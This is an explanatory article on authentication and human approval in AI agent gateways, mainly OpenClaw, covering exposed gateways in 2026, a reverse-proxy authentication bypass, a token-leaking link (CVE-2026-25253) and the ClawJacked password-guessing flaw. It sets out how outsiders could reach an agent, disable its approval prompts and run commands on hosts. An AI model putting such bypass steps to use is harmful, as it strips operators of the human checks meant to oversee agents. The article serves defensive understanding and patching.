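# Authentication for AI agent gateways: who can reach the chat, and who can approve

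## What an agent gateway is, and what approving by chat involves

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can act on a computer as well as answer questions. An agent gateway is the server between the agent and the people who talk to it. The gateway receives messages from chat apps and web pages, passes them to the model, runs the tools the model calls and sends the replies back. If the operator (the person who set the agent up) requires approval for risky actions, the gateway also sends those actions to a human and waits for an answer. So anyone who can get a message to the gateway can try to instruct the agent, and anyone whose "approve" the gateway accepts can authorize actions on the machines and accounts the agent controls.

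OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent with a fairly typical layout, and in 2026 people left its gateways exposed more often than any other product's. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes the gateway as a background process on the user's own computer or a rented server. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, this process holds the connections to all the chat channels: WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal, iMessage and its own web chat. The operator manages it through control clients, which can be a web panel, a desktop app or a command-line program. Other devices, which OpenClaw calls nodes, can give the agent access to their camera or location, or let it run commands on them.

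A control surface is any endpoint through which someone can instruct the agent, configure it or approve its actions, such as a web panel, a programming interface or a chat channel. A single control surface may allow all three. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol* uses the same interface for chat, agent runs, devices and approvals.

### From a chat message to a running command

Suppose that Priya runs a small web shop and has an agent on its server. The server is filling up, so she asks the agent on Telegram to clear out the old logs. The agent can use the shell, the text interface through which a computer takes commands, and Priya has told the gateway to ask before it runs anything unfamiliar. On OpenClaw the request would go roughly like this:

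1. Telegram delivers the message, and the gateway checks whether it admits Priya's account.
2. The gateway hands the message to the model, along with the earlier conversation and a description of the available tools.
3. The model proposes a shell command that deletes log files more than thirty days old. At this point the command is only text.
4. The gateway compares the command with its policy and finds that it needs approval. It stores the proposal under an ID and returns that ID to the agent at once.
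5. A prompt with the command and the ID goes out to the control clients and, if Priya has set this up, to a chat.
6. Priya replies with `/approve`, the ID and one of three decisions: `allow-once`, `allow-always` or `deny`.
7. The gateway checks that she may decide, runs the command and tells the agent that it has finished. The agent reports back to her.

Here, an approval is a recorded human decision that lets the agent carry out an action it has proposed. If nobody answers, the proposal expires after 30 minutes by default and the command does not run, according to the advanced part of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*. Choosing `allow-always` can store an entry that lets later matching commands run without a prompt. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can also relay its permission prompts to a chat app.

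Priya sent a request and an approval by the same route. A sender is any person or program whose messages reach the agent; an approver is a sender who is also allowed to approve or deny requests. To the gateway, both are accounts that send text, so it needs a rule to tell them apart. OpenClaw's rule depends on the channel. On Slack and Microsoft Teams, anyone who already has permission to give commands in a chat can, by default, approve requests made there. On Discord and Telegram, the gateway checks a list of approvers, so everyone in a Telegram topic may see a prompt that only a few of them can answer.

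All this assumes that there is an approval prompt. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes a default for a single trusted operator in which commands run on the host without one. The developers call this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". On such a gateway, steps 4 to 6 don't happen, and getting a message to the agent may be enough to get a command run.

### The terms

Seven terms recur in the design of these systems. Some of them sound more alike than they are.

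- Authentication means establishing who is making a request. NIST, the US standards institute, includes processes and devices here as well as human users. Example: the gateway demands a password from Priya's laptop before it opens the control panel.
- Authorization means deciding whether that party may do what the request asks. Example: the gateway recognizes an intern's account, answers his question about opening hours and refuses his attempt to approve a command.
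- Loopback is the network address (127.0.0.1, or localhost) that only programs on the same machine can reach directly. Example: a gateway that listens only on loopback answers the browser on Priya's desktop and ignores the one on her colleague's.
- A bearer token is a secret string that gives access to whoever presents it. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *RFC 6750*, the standards document on using such tokens over the web, make possession the only condition. Example: a colleague who copies the token from Priya's settings gets in exactly as she does.
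- Device pairing means enrolling a new device or chat account with the gateway, normally after an existing operator confirms it. Example: Priya's new phone asks to connect, she confirms it from her laptop, and the gateway issues the phone a token for its later visits.
- A scope is a named permission attached to a login. Example: under OpenClaw's *Operator scopes*, a program that holds only `operator.write` can send messages and invoke tools, but it needs `operator.approvals` to decide approvals.
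- An allow-list is a stored list, either of people whom the gateway admits or of tools and commands that run without asking. Example: Priya's account on the list of people lets her talk to the agent, while a search program on the list of commands lets the agent search her files without a prompt.

Scopes separate chatting from approving only if different logins carry different scopes, and with a shared bearer token they often don't. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, anyone who calls the gateway's web interface with the shared token or password receives the full default set of scopes, including approvals and administration, even if the request names a narrower set. PraisonAI, another agent framework with a gateway, offers finer scopes, but according to its *Gateway Operator Scopes*, every authenticated client gets all of them until the operator writes a policy. This is convenient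 and probably harmless for one person with one agent, but in an office, a colleague who is given a token so that she can chat can also use it to approve.

### Five positions from which someone may reach a gateway

The network is only part of securing a gateway, though security advice tends to start there. A stranger may be in any of five places.

- On the internet. A gateway that listens on a public address, or sits behind a router that forwards its port, accepts connections from anywhere. The operator may not have chosen this knowingly. When OpenClaw detects that it is running in a container (a packaged environment that many people use to install server software), it listens on all network interfaces by default. Docker, the usual container software, routes published ports through rules of its own, so a host firewall that seems to close the port may fail to do so.
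- On the same local network. This takes in colleagues' laptops, visitors' phones and whatever else has joined the Wi-Fi. Finding the gateway need not be hard. OpenClaw can announce its port to the local network for the convenience of other devices, and in the fullest setting the announcement includes a file path that reveals the user's name.
- On the same machine. Other programs, and other people with accounts there, can reach loopback. Gateways tend to trust them more: OpenClaw pairs direct loopback connections automatically, although its usual login still applies. A proxy, meaning a server that receives outside requests and passes them on, complicates matters, because from the same machine it can make a distant visitor look local. OpenClaw therefore withholds local treatment from requests that carry the marks of forwarding.
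- On a web page open in the user's browser. The author of the page may be on another continent, but the page's code runs in a browser on the user's machine and may be able to open a connection to loopback. The gateway then receives what looks like local traffic. The browser does attach the page's origin, the address of the site it came from, and a gateway that checks the origin can turn the page away.
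- In the same chat room. A member of the room needs no network path to the gateway, since the chat service delivers the message. What counts here is the member's chat account and the gateway's allow-list of people. By the defaults in OpenClaw's *Security*, most channels answer an unknown direct message with a pairing code and restrict groups by allow-list. A few workspace channels accept anyone who belongs to the workspace.

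Listening only on loopback is the standard precaution, and a good one, because it blocks direct connections from the internet and the local network. By itself, it does not protect against another program on the machine, a web page in the browser or a member of the chat room.

### An office agent with no login

A hypothetical office has an agent with shell access to the file server. The gateway listens on the local network without a login, so that staff can open the panel from any desk. This gateway fails open, meaning that it grants access when a security setting is missing. Present-day OpenClaw fails closed, meaning that it refuses access when a security setting is missing, so it would refuse to start with this setup.

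Everyone who can message an agent shares whatever authority its tools have. OpenClaw sums up the common failure as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". For example, a guest who joins the office Wi-Fi and opens the panel can talk to the agent, which has no way to tell that he is a guest. He needs no special skill to ask what is in the shared folders or what the agent did for other people yesterday, or perhaps to have it send a message from one of the office's accounts.

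Now suppose that shell commands outside the command allow-list need approval, and that the prompts go only to Dana, the office manager, on her phone. The guest asks the agent to delete a client's folder. Dana sees a command she did not ask for and may refuse it, or she may assume that a colleague wanted it and tap "approve" on her way to a meeting. The protection is imperfect, but the guest now needs somebody who works there to approve his request.

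Suppose instead that the panel shows pending approvals to whoever has it open. The guest makes his request, sees the prompt on his own screen and clicks "approve". The human check no longer protects anyone, because the same stranger can make a request and approve it. The procedure has worked as designed, and the log will show an approved command. If the guest chose to always allow it, matching commands may run without a prompt after he leaves. If the panel also lets him change settings, he can turn approvals off entirely.

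The prompt may even do harm, because an office that believes a human checks every command may well give its agent more powerful tools than it otherwise would.

A password would keep the guest out, but every employee who knows it could still approve their own requests. Whether this matters depends on what the approval is for. Priya also approves her own requests, which is fine because the approval prompt guards against a model that has misunderstood her or followed instructions planted in a document it read, and she is the best judge of what she meant. OpenClaw's developers intend approvals as this kind of check. The main part of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes them as a way to reduce accidental execution, and expressly not as a boundary between users. The developers recommend separate gateways for people who do not trust one another.

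An office that wants protection from its own members as well as from the model's mistakes needs an approver other than the requester.

### The precedent of operations bots

System administrators faced this problem before language models were involved. Their chat rooms had bots that restarted servers or deployed software when somebody typed a command, and some of those commands could stop a business from operating. One such bot, PoshBot, has a feature called *Command Approvals* that lets an administrator mark commands as requiring approval. When someone issues a marked command, the bot holds it as pending until a member of a designated approver group approves or denies it by its execution ID. If nobody does so in time, the bot cancels it. The list of pending commands shows who issued each one, when, which groups may approve it and when it will expire.

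The administrator writes the rules as patterns. A rule might cover every command in a plugin that begins with "remove", or any command with "deploy" in its name. Each rule names its approver groups, and a single member of any of those groups can decide.

Requiring approval from a group does not by itself prevent self-approval, because the person who issues a command may well belong to that group. PoshBot has a separate setting called peer approval, which an administrator has to turn on, that requires a different member of the group to decide. The documentation connects this with the "four eyes" approach, in which two people must look at anything dangerous.

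Peer approval, where two people must agree, depends on authentication that can tell them apart. It would have stopped the guest only if the office could tell him from Dana. A gateway without a login can distinguish connections but not the people using them, so one person could open a second browser window and approve their own request. A single shared password has much the same defect.

Agents also differ from PoshBot in who writes the command. A PoshBot user types a named command that an administrator has installed, so everyone in the room knows roughly what it will do. With an agent, the user describes an aim and the model writes the command, so the approver has to judge a line of shell that the requester may never have imagined. This makes it more important to know whether an approval covers only the command on the screen or every later use of the same program. On OpenClaw's command allow-list,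 for instance, an entry that names a program without restricting its arguments covers every use of that program, so permission to tidy one folder could extend to emptying another.

Four questions can therefore be put to any gateway, and each depends to some extent on the answers before it:

1. Who can reach the endpoint? All five positions count here, including the chat room, where no firewall applies.
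2. How does the gateway identify the sender? It might go by a personal login, a shared token, a chat account, a local address or nothing.
3. May that sender approve? A gateway that admits someone to the conversation has not yet answered this, unless it treats every sender as an approver.
4. What exactly does the approval cover? It may permit one command with its arguments fixed, one program however the agent uses it, or everything until further notice.

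## OpenClaw gateways left open to the internet

In January 2026, many people put OpenClaw gateways on the public internet, often without meaning to. The software engineer Peter Steinberger had released the software as Clawdbot in November 2025 and renamed it Moltbot on 27 January at the request of Anthropic, whose chatbot is called Claude, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. It became OpenClaw two or three days later. Willison (2026) searched the project's change history and found two earlier names, Warelay and CLAWDIS. The names matter because researchers later used the one shown on a control panel to guess how old the software behind it was.

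The assistant spread quickly. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, Steinberger celebrated 53,000 GitHub stars (bookmarks from other developers) in one week, and the count had passed 100,000 by the time of 404 Media's article. Many people who adopted tools like this had little experience running a server. James Wilson, an editor at the security news show Risky Business, complained in Krebs on Security (2026) that far too many users were installing the assistant on personal devices without first isolating it.

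### What O'Reilly found

Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, is a penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their systems. On 25 January (the date AI CERTs gives), he searched for Clawdbot gateways on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found hundreds of control panels. AppSec Adventures' *Hacking Clawdbot and Eating Lobster Souls* (2026), a summary of O'Reilly's article, attributes the exposure to misconfiguration and leftover development defaults. Some of the gateways gave root access, meaning full control of the machine.

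According to O'Reilly's account in Krebs on Security, a stranger who reached a badly configured panel could read the agent's whole configuration file, including the keys, tokens and secrets it uses to log in to other services. The stranger could also download months of private messages and attachments from every chat app the agent used, message the owner's contacts as the owner, and insert messages into ongoing conversations. Where there was no login, the stranger could run commands too. Copied keys would keep working after the panel was closed, until the owner replaced them.

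O'Reilly also pointed out that whoever controls the gateway can remove messages or alter replies before its owner sees them. This is a problem for anyone who relies on approvals, because a human approver judges a command by what the screen shows, and a stranger may be able to change that. The stranger probably wouldn't need to, since someone who has connected as a control client could presumably answer the approval prompts directly.

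Most of the gateways that O'Reilly checked by hand, however, had some protection. *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026) quotes an article by the reporter Connor Jones in which O'Reilly said that eight had no authentication and the rest had "varying levels of protection". HackingPassion, a security blog, adds that forty-seven had a working login and that the others fell somewhere between that and no authentication.

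### How a proxy made strangers look local

Bitdefender, an antivirus company, blamed the open gateways on OpenClaw trusting connections from its own machine while running behind reverse proxies. People have good reasons to use these proxies, such as adding encryption or giving a service a proper web address.

Suppose that Priya had set up her shop's gateway in mid-January.

1. Her gateway listens only on loopback. She sets no password, because only programs on the server can connect.
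2. She would like to open the panel on her phone, so she installs a proxy on the same server and points a web address at it. For each visitor, the proxy opens its own connection to the gateway over loopback.
3. A stranger opens the web address. The proxy passes his request on and adds a header, a line of extra information, containing his real address.
4. The gateway sees a connection from 127.0.0.1. It ignores the header, because Priya has not listed the proxy as trusted.
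5. The gateway therefore classifies the stranger as local. It has no password to ask him for, and it pairs his browser automatically, as it would any device on the same machine.

Ignoring the header in step 4 is good practice, because anyone can write anything in a header. The mistake was falling back on the connection's address, which was the proxy's. When the proxy ran on the same machine as the gateway, the gateway gave that address its highest level of trust.

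The pairing request also listed permissions for the new device. A silent confirmation presumably granted these along with the pairing, so nobody would have had the chance to let a new user into the chat but deny the other permissions.

O'Reilly and Steinberger (2026), in *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy*, added the missing check for forwarded connections on 26 January. The gateway now looks for either of two headers that proxies commonly add. If it finds one, and the connection does not come from a proxy that the operator has listed as trusted, it no longer treats the visitor as local. The gateway doesn't have to rely on the address in the header, because the header's presence is enough to show that the visitor may be on another machine.

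With the patch, the gateway no longer automatically pairs the browser of the stranger in step 5. If the gateway has no login, like Priya's, the connection fails with a message that a login is necessary behind a proxy. The patch includes a test that starts a gateway without a token, connects over loopback with a forwarding header and checks that the gateway refuses the connection. O'Reilly and Steinberger also made the gateway log a warning and extended OpenClaw's built-in security audit to warn operators who run the panel on loopback without listing any trusted proxies.

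According to the patch's description, the old behaviour was "potentially bypassing authentication and auto-approving device pairing". The word "potentially" probably matters, because Priya was exposed through having set no password, and a gateway with a password may well have still required it. That would fit with the forty-seven working logins.

The code for the January rule still treats visitors as local if their proxy adds neither of the two headers. Once an operator lists her proxy as trusted, the gateway accepts the address in the header, so the rule also depends on how she sets up the proxy. O'Reilly and Steinberger therefore told operators to have the proxy overwrite any forwarding header that arrives from outside, because if the proxy only appends to it, a visitor can put a false address in first.

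Two later flaws came from much the same assumption:

- The component that receives messages from BlueBubbles, a program that relays iMessage, accepted any request from loopback as authenticated. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), a security notice from February, an outsider who came through a proxy could therefore skip the password and inject messages. Nobody needed the control panel for this. The outsider became a sender, with whatever authority the agent gave to people who wrote to it on iMessage.
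- GitLab's *CVE-2026-35656* (2026), from March, concerns gateways whose operators had listed their trusted proxies. A visitor could forge a loopback address in the forwarding header, and the gateway could accept it as the place he came from.

So the developers had to fix the same idea at least three times in about two months. OpenClaw's current rule is stricter. If the operator has set a token or password but has not listed a proxy that runs on the same machine, the gateway rejects requests that come through that proxy, because it cannot identify the sender.

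O'Reilly was not very surprised. He told 404 Media that badly configured logins and exposed administration pages have been around as long as the web. He also said that Steinberger responded immediately and without getting defensive.

### Which address OpenClaw listened on by default

The proxy fault affected gateways that listened on loopback. Another explanation for the open gateways is that OpenClaw listened on every network interface by default. Samer gives a version of this explanation in *40,000 OpenClaw Instances Exposed, And the Number Is Growing*, with Docker as the root cause.

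For an ordinary computer, the project's code and documentation contradict it:

- In late January 2026, the audit code in O'Reilly and Steinberger's patch read a missing address setting as loopback. It also flagged any gateway that listened more widely without a login.
- By version 2026.2.15, in mid-February, OpenClaw's troubleshooting notes included a startup error for this combination: the gateway refused to listen beyond loopback without a token or password. OpenClaw's *Gateway CLI*, the guide to running it from the command line, calls this a "safety guardrail".
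- The current documentation gives loopback as the default on ordinary hosts, and the gateway still refuses to listen more widely without a login.

Two current pages of OpenClaw's official documentation give different defaults for gateways in containers. The page on network exposure gives the default mentioned earlier, listening on all interfaces. *Configuration — gateway* says the default is loopback in containers too, so with Docker's normal networking nobody outside the container can reach the gateway. That page then explains how to get around this, for example by listening on all interfaces.

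The disagreement may not matter much in practice. On either account, someone who runs OpenClaw in Docker and wants to use the panel is likely to end up with a gateway that listens on all interfaces, either by default or because they followed a help page. Whether the gateway is reachable from the internet depends on a separate setting, which controls how Docker publishes the container's port on the host. Docker publishes on every host interface by default, which supports Samer's point about containers. But neither page gives a date for the container rule, which may be more recent than the January exposures.

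Other people had a reason to change the default loopback setting. On a laptop, loopback works without extra setup because the browser is on the same machine. On a rented server, the user can't reach the panel without setting up a tunnel, a proxy or a wider address, and a wider address is the easiest. Rented servers appear often in the scans. Modat, a company that maps internet-connected devices, found a heavy concentration at the hosting company DigitalOcean, followed by Amazon's cloud and the French host OVH. Strobes, a security vendor, saw similar clusters and suspected that people were copying insecure setup templates, so that several hundred people ended up repeating one person's mistake.

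### What the internet counts measured

An "exposed" gateway can mean three things. A gateway is reachable if an outsider can connect to it or load its panel. It runs a vulnerable version if its software contains a known flaw, which an outsider may or may not be able to exploit. It is usable without a login if anyone who connects can give it instructions. If Priya put an up-to-date gateway with a long random password on a public address, a scanner would count it as exposed, along with the eight that O'Reilly found open.

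Reachability is the easiest to measure. A scanner requests a page from each internet address and checks whether it looks like OpenClaw's panel. The page often contains a clue to the version too. To find out whether the login works, a researcher has to try connecting to a stranger's computer, which may be illegal. This is presumably why the big scans don't report it.

The early counts were small and rather confused. Xcitium's *ClawdBot Security Flaw Exposes 900+ AI Gateways Worldwide* gives more than 900 gateways, "many" of them without authentication. AI CERTs reports about 1,009 panels on 25 January that showed no password prompt, but a missing prompt is weak evidence of a missing login. The January version checked logins when the page opened a connection to the gateway, so a panel could load without a prompt and then fail to work. The current software checks at the same point, and parts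 of its panel are visible before anyone signs in.

A figure of about 1,860 also circulates, but it is best not relied on because sources disagree about its origin. AI CERTs credits it to a follow-up scan by the security firm Knostic, while HackingPassion reports that O'Reilly found over 1,800 panels himself within seconds, though he himself said "hundreds".

OpenClaw can announce itself on its local network, and on some servers these announcements were visible from the internet. On 28 January, Modat found 1,487 such hosts and tested whether an outsider could open the control panel at the announced ports. This worked on 88 of them, or about 6 percent. Counting every announcing host as an open panel would have given a figure about 17 times too high.

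STRIKE, the research team at the security-rating company SecurityScorecard, scanned the whole internet and found control panels at 28,663 addresses in 76 countries, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 9 February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives 40,214 instances at the same 28,663 addresses. Both figures cover gateways that were reachable, and they are compatible because one address can host several gateways.

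SecurityScorecard judged 12,812 of the instances open to remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run their own programs on the machine. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* connects this with outdated software versions. The count is a judgement about the software and does not show whether anyone tried to exploit the flaws on these machines. Some flaws also require the victim to do something. For example, an attack through the owner's browser works only if the owner opens a malicious web page, but it can work even when the gateway is not reachable from the internet.

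The February articles describe 63 percent of deployments as vulnerable, but 12,812 is about 45 percent of the addresses and 32 percent of the instances, so the 63 percent must include something broader, perhaps any known flaw. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4 percent. HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* reports the team's counts behind that figure, which is 15,200 instances open to remote code execution divided by 42,900 addresses. The 35.4 percent probably measures something narrower than the 63 percent did, so the lower figure does not show that owners had been patching.

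The figure of 135,000 also comes from SecurityScorecard. *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* credits it to the company's STRIKE team and gives it as the total at the time of writing. The team's public dashboard refreshed every fifteen minutes, so journalists who looked at different times got different numbers. The figure counts reachable instances, which doesn't mean anybody could command all of them.

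| Count | Author and date | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | O'Reilly, 25 January | Reachable panels |
| 8 | O'Reilly, late January | Usable without a login, among gateways he examined by hand |
| 88 of 1,487 | Modat, 28 January | Reachable panels, among hosts announcing the service |
| 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses | SecurityScorecard, around 9 February | Reachable |
| 12,812 | SecurityScorecard, around 9 February | Judged open to remote code execution |
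| 15,200, from a scan with 42,900 addresses | SecurityScorecard, undated | Judged open to remote code execution |
| More than 135,000 | SecurityScorecard, undated | Reachable |

Jeremy Turner, who leads the company's threat research, attributed the rise to adoption. He said the first scan for a flaw normally finds the most cases and the number falls as people patch, but here it kept growing. The software was spreading fast, so he may be right. Some of the later growth may also just reflect the scan reaching more of the internet, since SecurityScorecard had found its first 40,000 instances within 24 hours of starting to scan.

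The total of 135,000 seems to be the newest with a known author. It came from a dashboard that changed every fifteen minutes, so the number of gateways open in October 2026 could be much higher or much lower.

Strobes used the name on each panel to estimate how many owners had updated. Of the panels it describes, 39.5 percent still had the name Clawdbot, 38.5 percent Moltbot and 22 percent OpenClaw. Important security patches arrived with the OpenClaw name, so Strobes concluded that the other 78 percent were probably running unpatched software. That inference is reasonable for those patches, but not for the proxy fault. O'Reilly and Steinberger fixed that fault on 26 January, the day before the change to Moltbot, so panels with the Moltbot name probably had the fix. For the proxy fault, the worrying panels are the 39.5 percent still named Clawdbot.

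### Evidence that anyone abused the open gateways

There is little first-hand evidence of strangers using these gateways. The strongest claim comes from the security company Intruder (2026), which said on 3 February that it had observed real exploitation, including credential theft. A claim of direct observation deserves some weight, but Intruder sells protection and made this one in a press release rather than an incident report. The release also lists plugins with hidden backdoors among the threats, and these can infect a gateway that no outsider can reach.

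Several better-documented attacks on OpenClaw users came through fake "skills" (downloadable add-ons for the agent) rather than open gateways. Fortune (2026) describes a report by OpenSourceMalware, which found fourteen of them in the project's public library within days. They looked like cryptocurrency trading tools and infected the computers of people who installed them. O'Reilly had shown how easy this was with a harmless skill of his own, inflating its download count by 4,000 to make it look popular. A gateway login does not prevent these attacks, because the owner installs the attacker's code himself.

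In another case, an attacker got a malicious package into an official update of Cline, an AI coding assistant. Thousands of systems then had OpenClaw installed with full access and without their owners' consent, according to Krebs on Security. The attack didn't require an exposed control panel, but it left some people with a gateway to secure that they didn't know they had.

SecurityScorecard's evidence is a statistical match between 549 exposed instances and earlier breach activity, which Infosecurity Magazine took as a sign that attackers were already at work. The match may only mean that an instance's address had appeared in a record of some breach, possibly before OpenClaw was on it, because cloud companies reassign addresses from one customer to another. Strobes reports about 53,300 instances on infrastructure with a breach history. The total number of instances had not grown nearly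 a hundredfold, so looser matching more likely explains the difference than a wave of break-ins. Turner's warning that somebody would build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) out of the exposed gateways was a prediction.

The other evidence is weaker. Rekt, a site that covers cryptocurrency losses, repeats the investor Shruti Gandhi's claim that she had 7,922 attacks in one weekend after using OpenClaw. Automated programs probe nearly every server, and a count of attempts does not show that any succeeded. PromptRiskDB, a database of AI security cases, records an attack on exposed Clawdbot panels in ten steps, from the first search to the theft of data. The record calls the attacker "the researcher", so it documents a demonstration.

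None of this rules out abuse of the gateways. Someone who steals an API key from an open panel may never use it in a way the owner notices. O'Reilly warned that data leaving through the agent's own integrations looks like normal traffic. A gateway that classified a stranger as a local user also probably did not record them as an outsider.

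## Web pages that reached agents on the user's own machine

Web pages can reach a gateway that listens only on loopback, because their code runs in a browser on the user's own machine. Early in 2026, researchers reported two flaws in OpenClaw that let a web page take over a gateway this way. Neither flaw involved a reverse proxy, and both could be exploited on gateways that internet scans could not find.

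Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which generally stops code on one site from reading another site's replies. Without it, any page could read your email in the background. A server can relax the policy for sites it trusts by sending a set of headers called CORS.

OpenClaw's control panel connects to the gateway through a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that both sides can send messages at any time. Browsers do not apply CORS to WebSockets, as Luz (2026) explains in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, so the server has to check the page's origin itself.

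Suppose Priya also has a gateway on her laptop and opens a recipe site with hostile code. The code can ask her browser to open a WebSocket to the gateway, but it can't alter the header in which the browser gives the recipe site as the origin. A gateway that compares this header with the origins it accepts will reject the connection. This comparison, called an origin check, works only against web pages, because a program outside the browser can send any origin, so a gateway also needs a login.

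### Local tools with no login

Developers often leave the login out of tools meant to run on their own machines. One such tool, MCP Inspector, tests servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to tools. It has a web interface and a local proxy, which can start programs because it has to start the server under test. According to the official advisory for CVE-2025-49596 (a CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue), the proxy in versions before 0.14.1 did not authenticate the interface, so anyone who could send the proxy a request could make it launch a command.

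A web page could send such a request. The same-origin policy did little to prevent this, because it mainly stops a page from reading the reply, and by then the command has already run. The developers fixed this by making the proxy require a per-session secret token and check the request's origin.

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, used to automatically start a local web server that also required no login. According to the advisory for CVE-2026-22812, any program on the machine could use this server to run shell commands with the user's privileges. Any website could do the same because the server's CORS settings were too permissive. The advisory lists 1.0.216 as the first fixed version. Commands sent directly to the server did not have to come from the model, so a prompt asking the user to approve the model's proposed commands would presumably not have appeared.

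OpenClaw also had a smaller flaw of this kind, in its optional browser extension. The extension relied on a local WebSocket that required no token, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-28458* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software. A website could connect to the WebSocket, steal the cookies that keep a user logged in to other sites, and run code in other tabs. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.1.

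### CVE-2026-25253: a link that gave away the token

OpenClaw's main gateway did have a login, but its control panel could be made to give away the gateway's token. The panel is a web page that stores the token in the browser so that the user doesn't have to re-enter it. It can also connect to a gateway at a different address, and it used to accept that address from the link that opened it.

OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), which carries the official advisory, attributes the flaw to the panel connecting to this address as soon as it loaded, without validating it. A stranger could therefore make a link that opened Priya's own panel but named the stranger's server as the gateway. The panel would connect to that server and send it the token without checking whether Priya had agreed to the new address. A longer token would not have helped, because the stranger received all of it.

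*1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), by depthfirst, the security company that reported the flaw, describes a second missing check, which let the gateway accept WebSockets from any origin. An attacker could therefore use a stolen token against a gateway they couldn't reach directly. The hostile page was still open in the victim's browser, so it could connect to the gateway over loopback and log in with the token that its author had just received. The official advisory mentions only that the browser acts as a bridge, which makes the attack sound like a single fault.

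The token carried the administration and approval scopes, which let the researcher turn off the approval prompts and make the agent run commands directly on the host instead of inside a container. The gateway let any login with enough privileges change both protections, so he did not need a flaw in either. In his demonstration, a command ran within milliseconds of the visit, and the victim saw no approval prompt.

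The Hacker News (2026) dates the fixed version, 2026.1.29, to 30 January. The panel now asks the user to confirm a new gateway address before it connects, though a user can still be fooled into confirming. The advisory does not mention a new origin check on the gateway, but by late February the gateway was checking the origin of connections presented as coming from the panel or the web chat. The developers had presumably added this check in the meantime. Updating does not cancel a token that has already leaked, and depthfirst advised users who suspected a leak to replace their tokens.

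The developers later had to restrict gateway addresses from other sources too:

- Until version 2026.2.14, a tool call could supply a gateway address of its own, as OSV's *CVE-2026-26322* describes. The host could then try to connect to other services on the machine or the private network.
- A notice from July, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), concerns an address chosen by the model. The software could send the gateway's credentials there. The address had to be on loopback, so the credentials did not go straight to the internet as they had in January.

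### ClawJacked: guessing the password from a web page

On 26 February, Oasis Security, a company that sells access management for AI agents, announced the other flaw, which became known as ClawJacked. Some pages confuse it with the stolen-token flaw. An article reposted on longform.social, for example, files it under CVE-2026-25253. Its own number is CVE-2026-32025, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The mistake could lead someone who installed version 2026.1.29 to believe that it fixed both flaws, but the fix for ClawJacked came in 2026.2.25.

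In this attack the page never obtained the token. It guessed the password of a gateway whose owner had chosen to use one. OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) lists three gaps, and Luz, who leads research at Oasis, explains how they combined:

- The origin check covered only the panel and the web chat. The developers had reasoned that the other clients, such as phone apps, do not run in a browser. But each client stated its own type when it connected, so a page could claim to be one of the exempt ones.
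- The limit on password guesses did not apply to loopback. Other addresses got ten attempts in 60 seconds, with a five-minute lockout for going over. The gateway did not even record failed attempts from loopback, so the owner would have found no trace of them in its log.
- The gateway paired new devices on loopback without asking anyone. Once the page had the password, it could enrol itself as a trusted device.

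Any one of these checks would probably have stopped most attacks. A full origin check would have refused the page immediately. A limit on guesses would have protected all but the most common passwords for hours or days. If pairing had required confirmation, a page with the right password would still have needed the owner to accept an unfamiliar device. The January patch for proxies did not help, because a browser connecting directly to loopback adds no forwarding header.

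The page ended up with an administrator's access. It could message the agent, read past conversations and logs, list the connected devices, and read the gateway's configuration with the secrets blanked out. According to Luz, the login also allowed it to approve the pairing of more devices and change the approval policies on connected ones, so here too, someone who got into the chat could also decide what needed approval.

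Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) compares this to a full compromise of the user's workstation. The researchers demonstrated only that they could guess a password, connect from an unrelated website and exchange messages with the agent. They say an attacker could also run shell commands on paired devices. That seems likely given the access, although Luz notes that each device's own security policy still applied to commands.

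The official advisory calls the flaw "serious, but conditional". An attack worked only if the gateway used a password, the user opened a malicious page, and the password was guessable. Oasis wrote that any website could take over an agent without user interaction. Oasis has a product to sell and OpenClaw's developers have a reputation to protect, so some difference in tone is expected. The advisory is right about the conditions, but the requirement that the password be guessable was easier to meet than it sounds.

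OpenClaw's developers released the fix within 24 hours of the report. The gateway now checks the origin of every direct connection from a browser, regardless of its stated client type. Wrong passwords from a web page count towards the guess limit even on loopback, and no page other than the panel can pair silently. These changes apply to browsers, and other programs on the same machine kept their automatic pairing and presumably their exemption from the limit.

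### Why a chosen password failed and a random token would not

In the laboratory, Luz made more than 300 password guesses a second using only code in a web page. At 300 guesses a second, trying every entry in a list of 10,000 common passwords would take about 33 seconds.

The table compares this with ten guesses a minute, the most the normal limit allows without a lockout. The first three rows use the list sizes that Luz gives, and the others are illustrations. On average, the right guess comes about halfway through the list.

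| What the page has to try | Possibilities | At 300 a second | At 10 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of common passwords | 100 | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Dictionary | 10,000 | 33 seconds | 17 hours |
| Large wordlist | 100,000 | 5.6 minutes | 7 days |
| A word from the 10,000, then two digits | 1 million | 56 minutes | 69 days |
| Eight random lowercase letters | 26⁸, about 209 billion | 22 years | 40,000 years |
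| Token of 32 random hexadecimal digits | 16³², about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.6 × 10²⁸ years | 6.5 × 10³¹ years |

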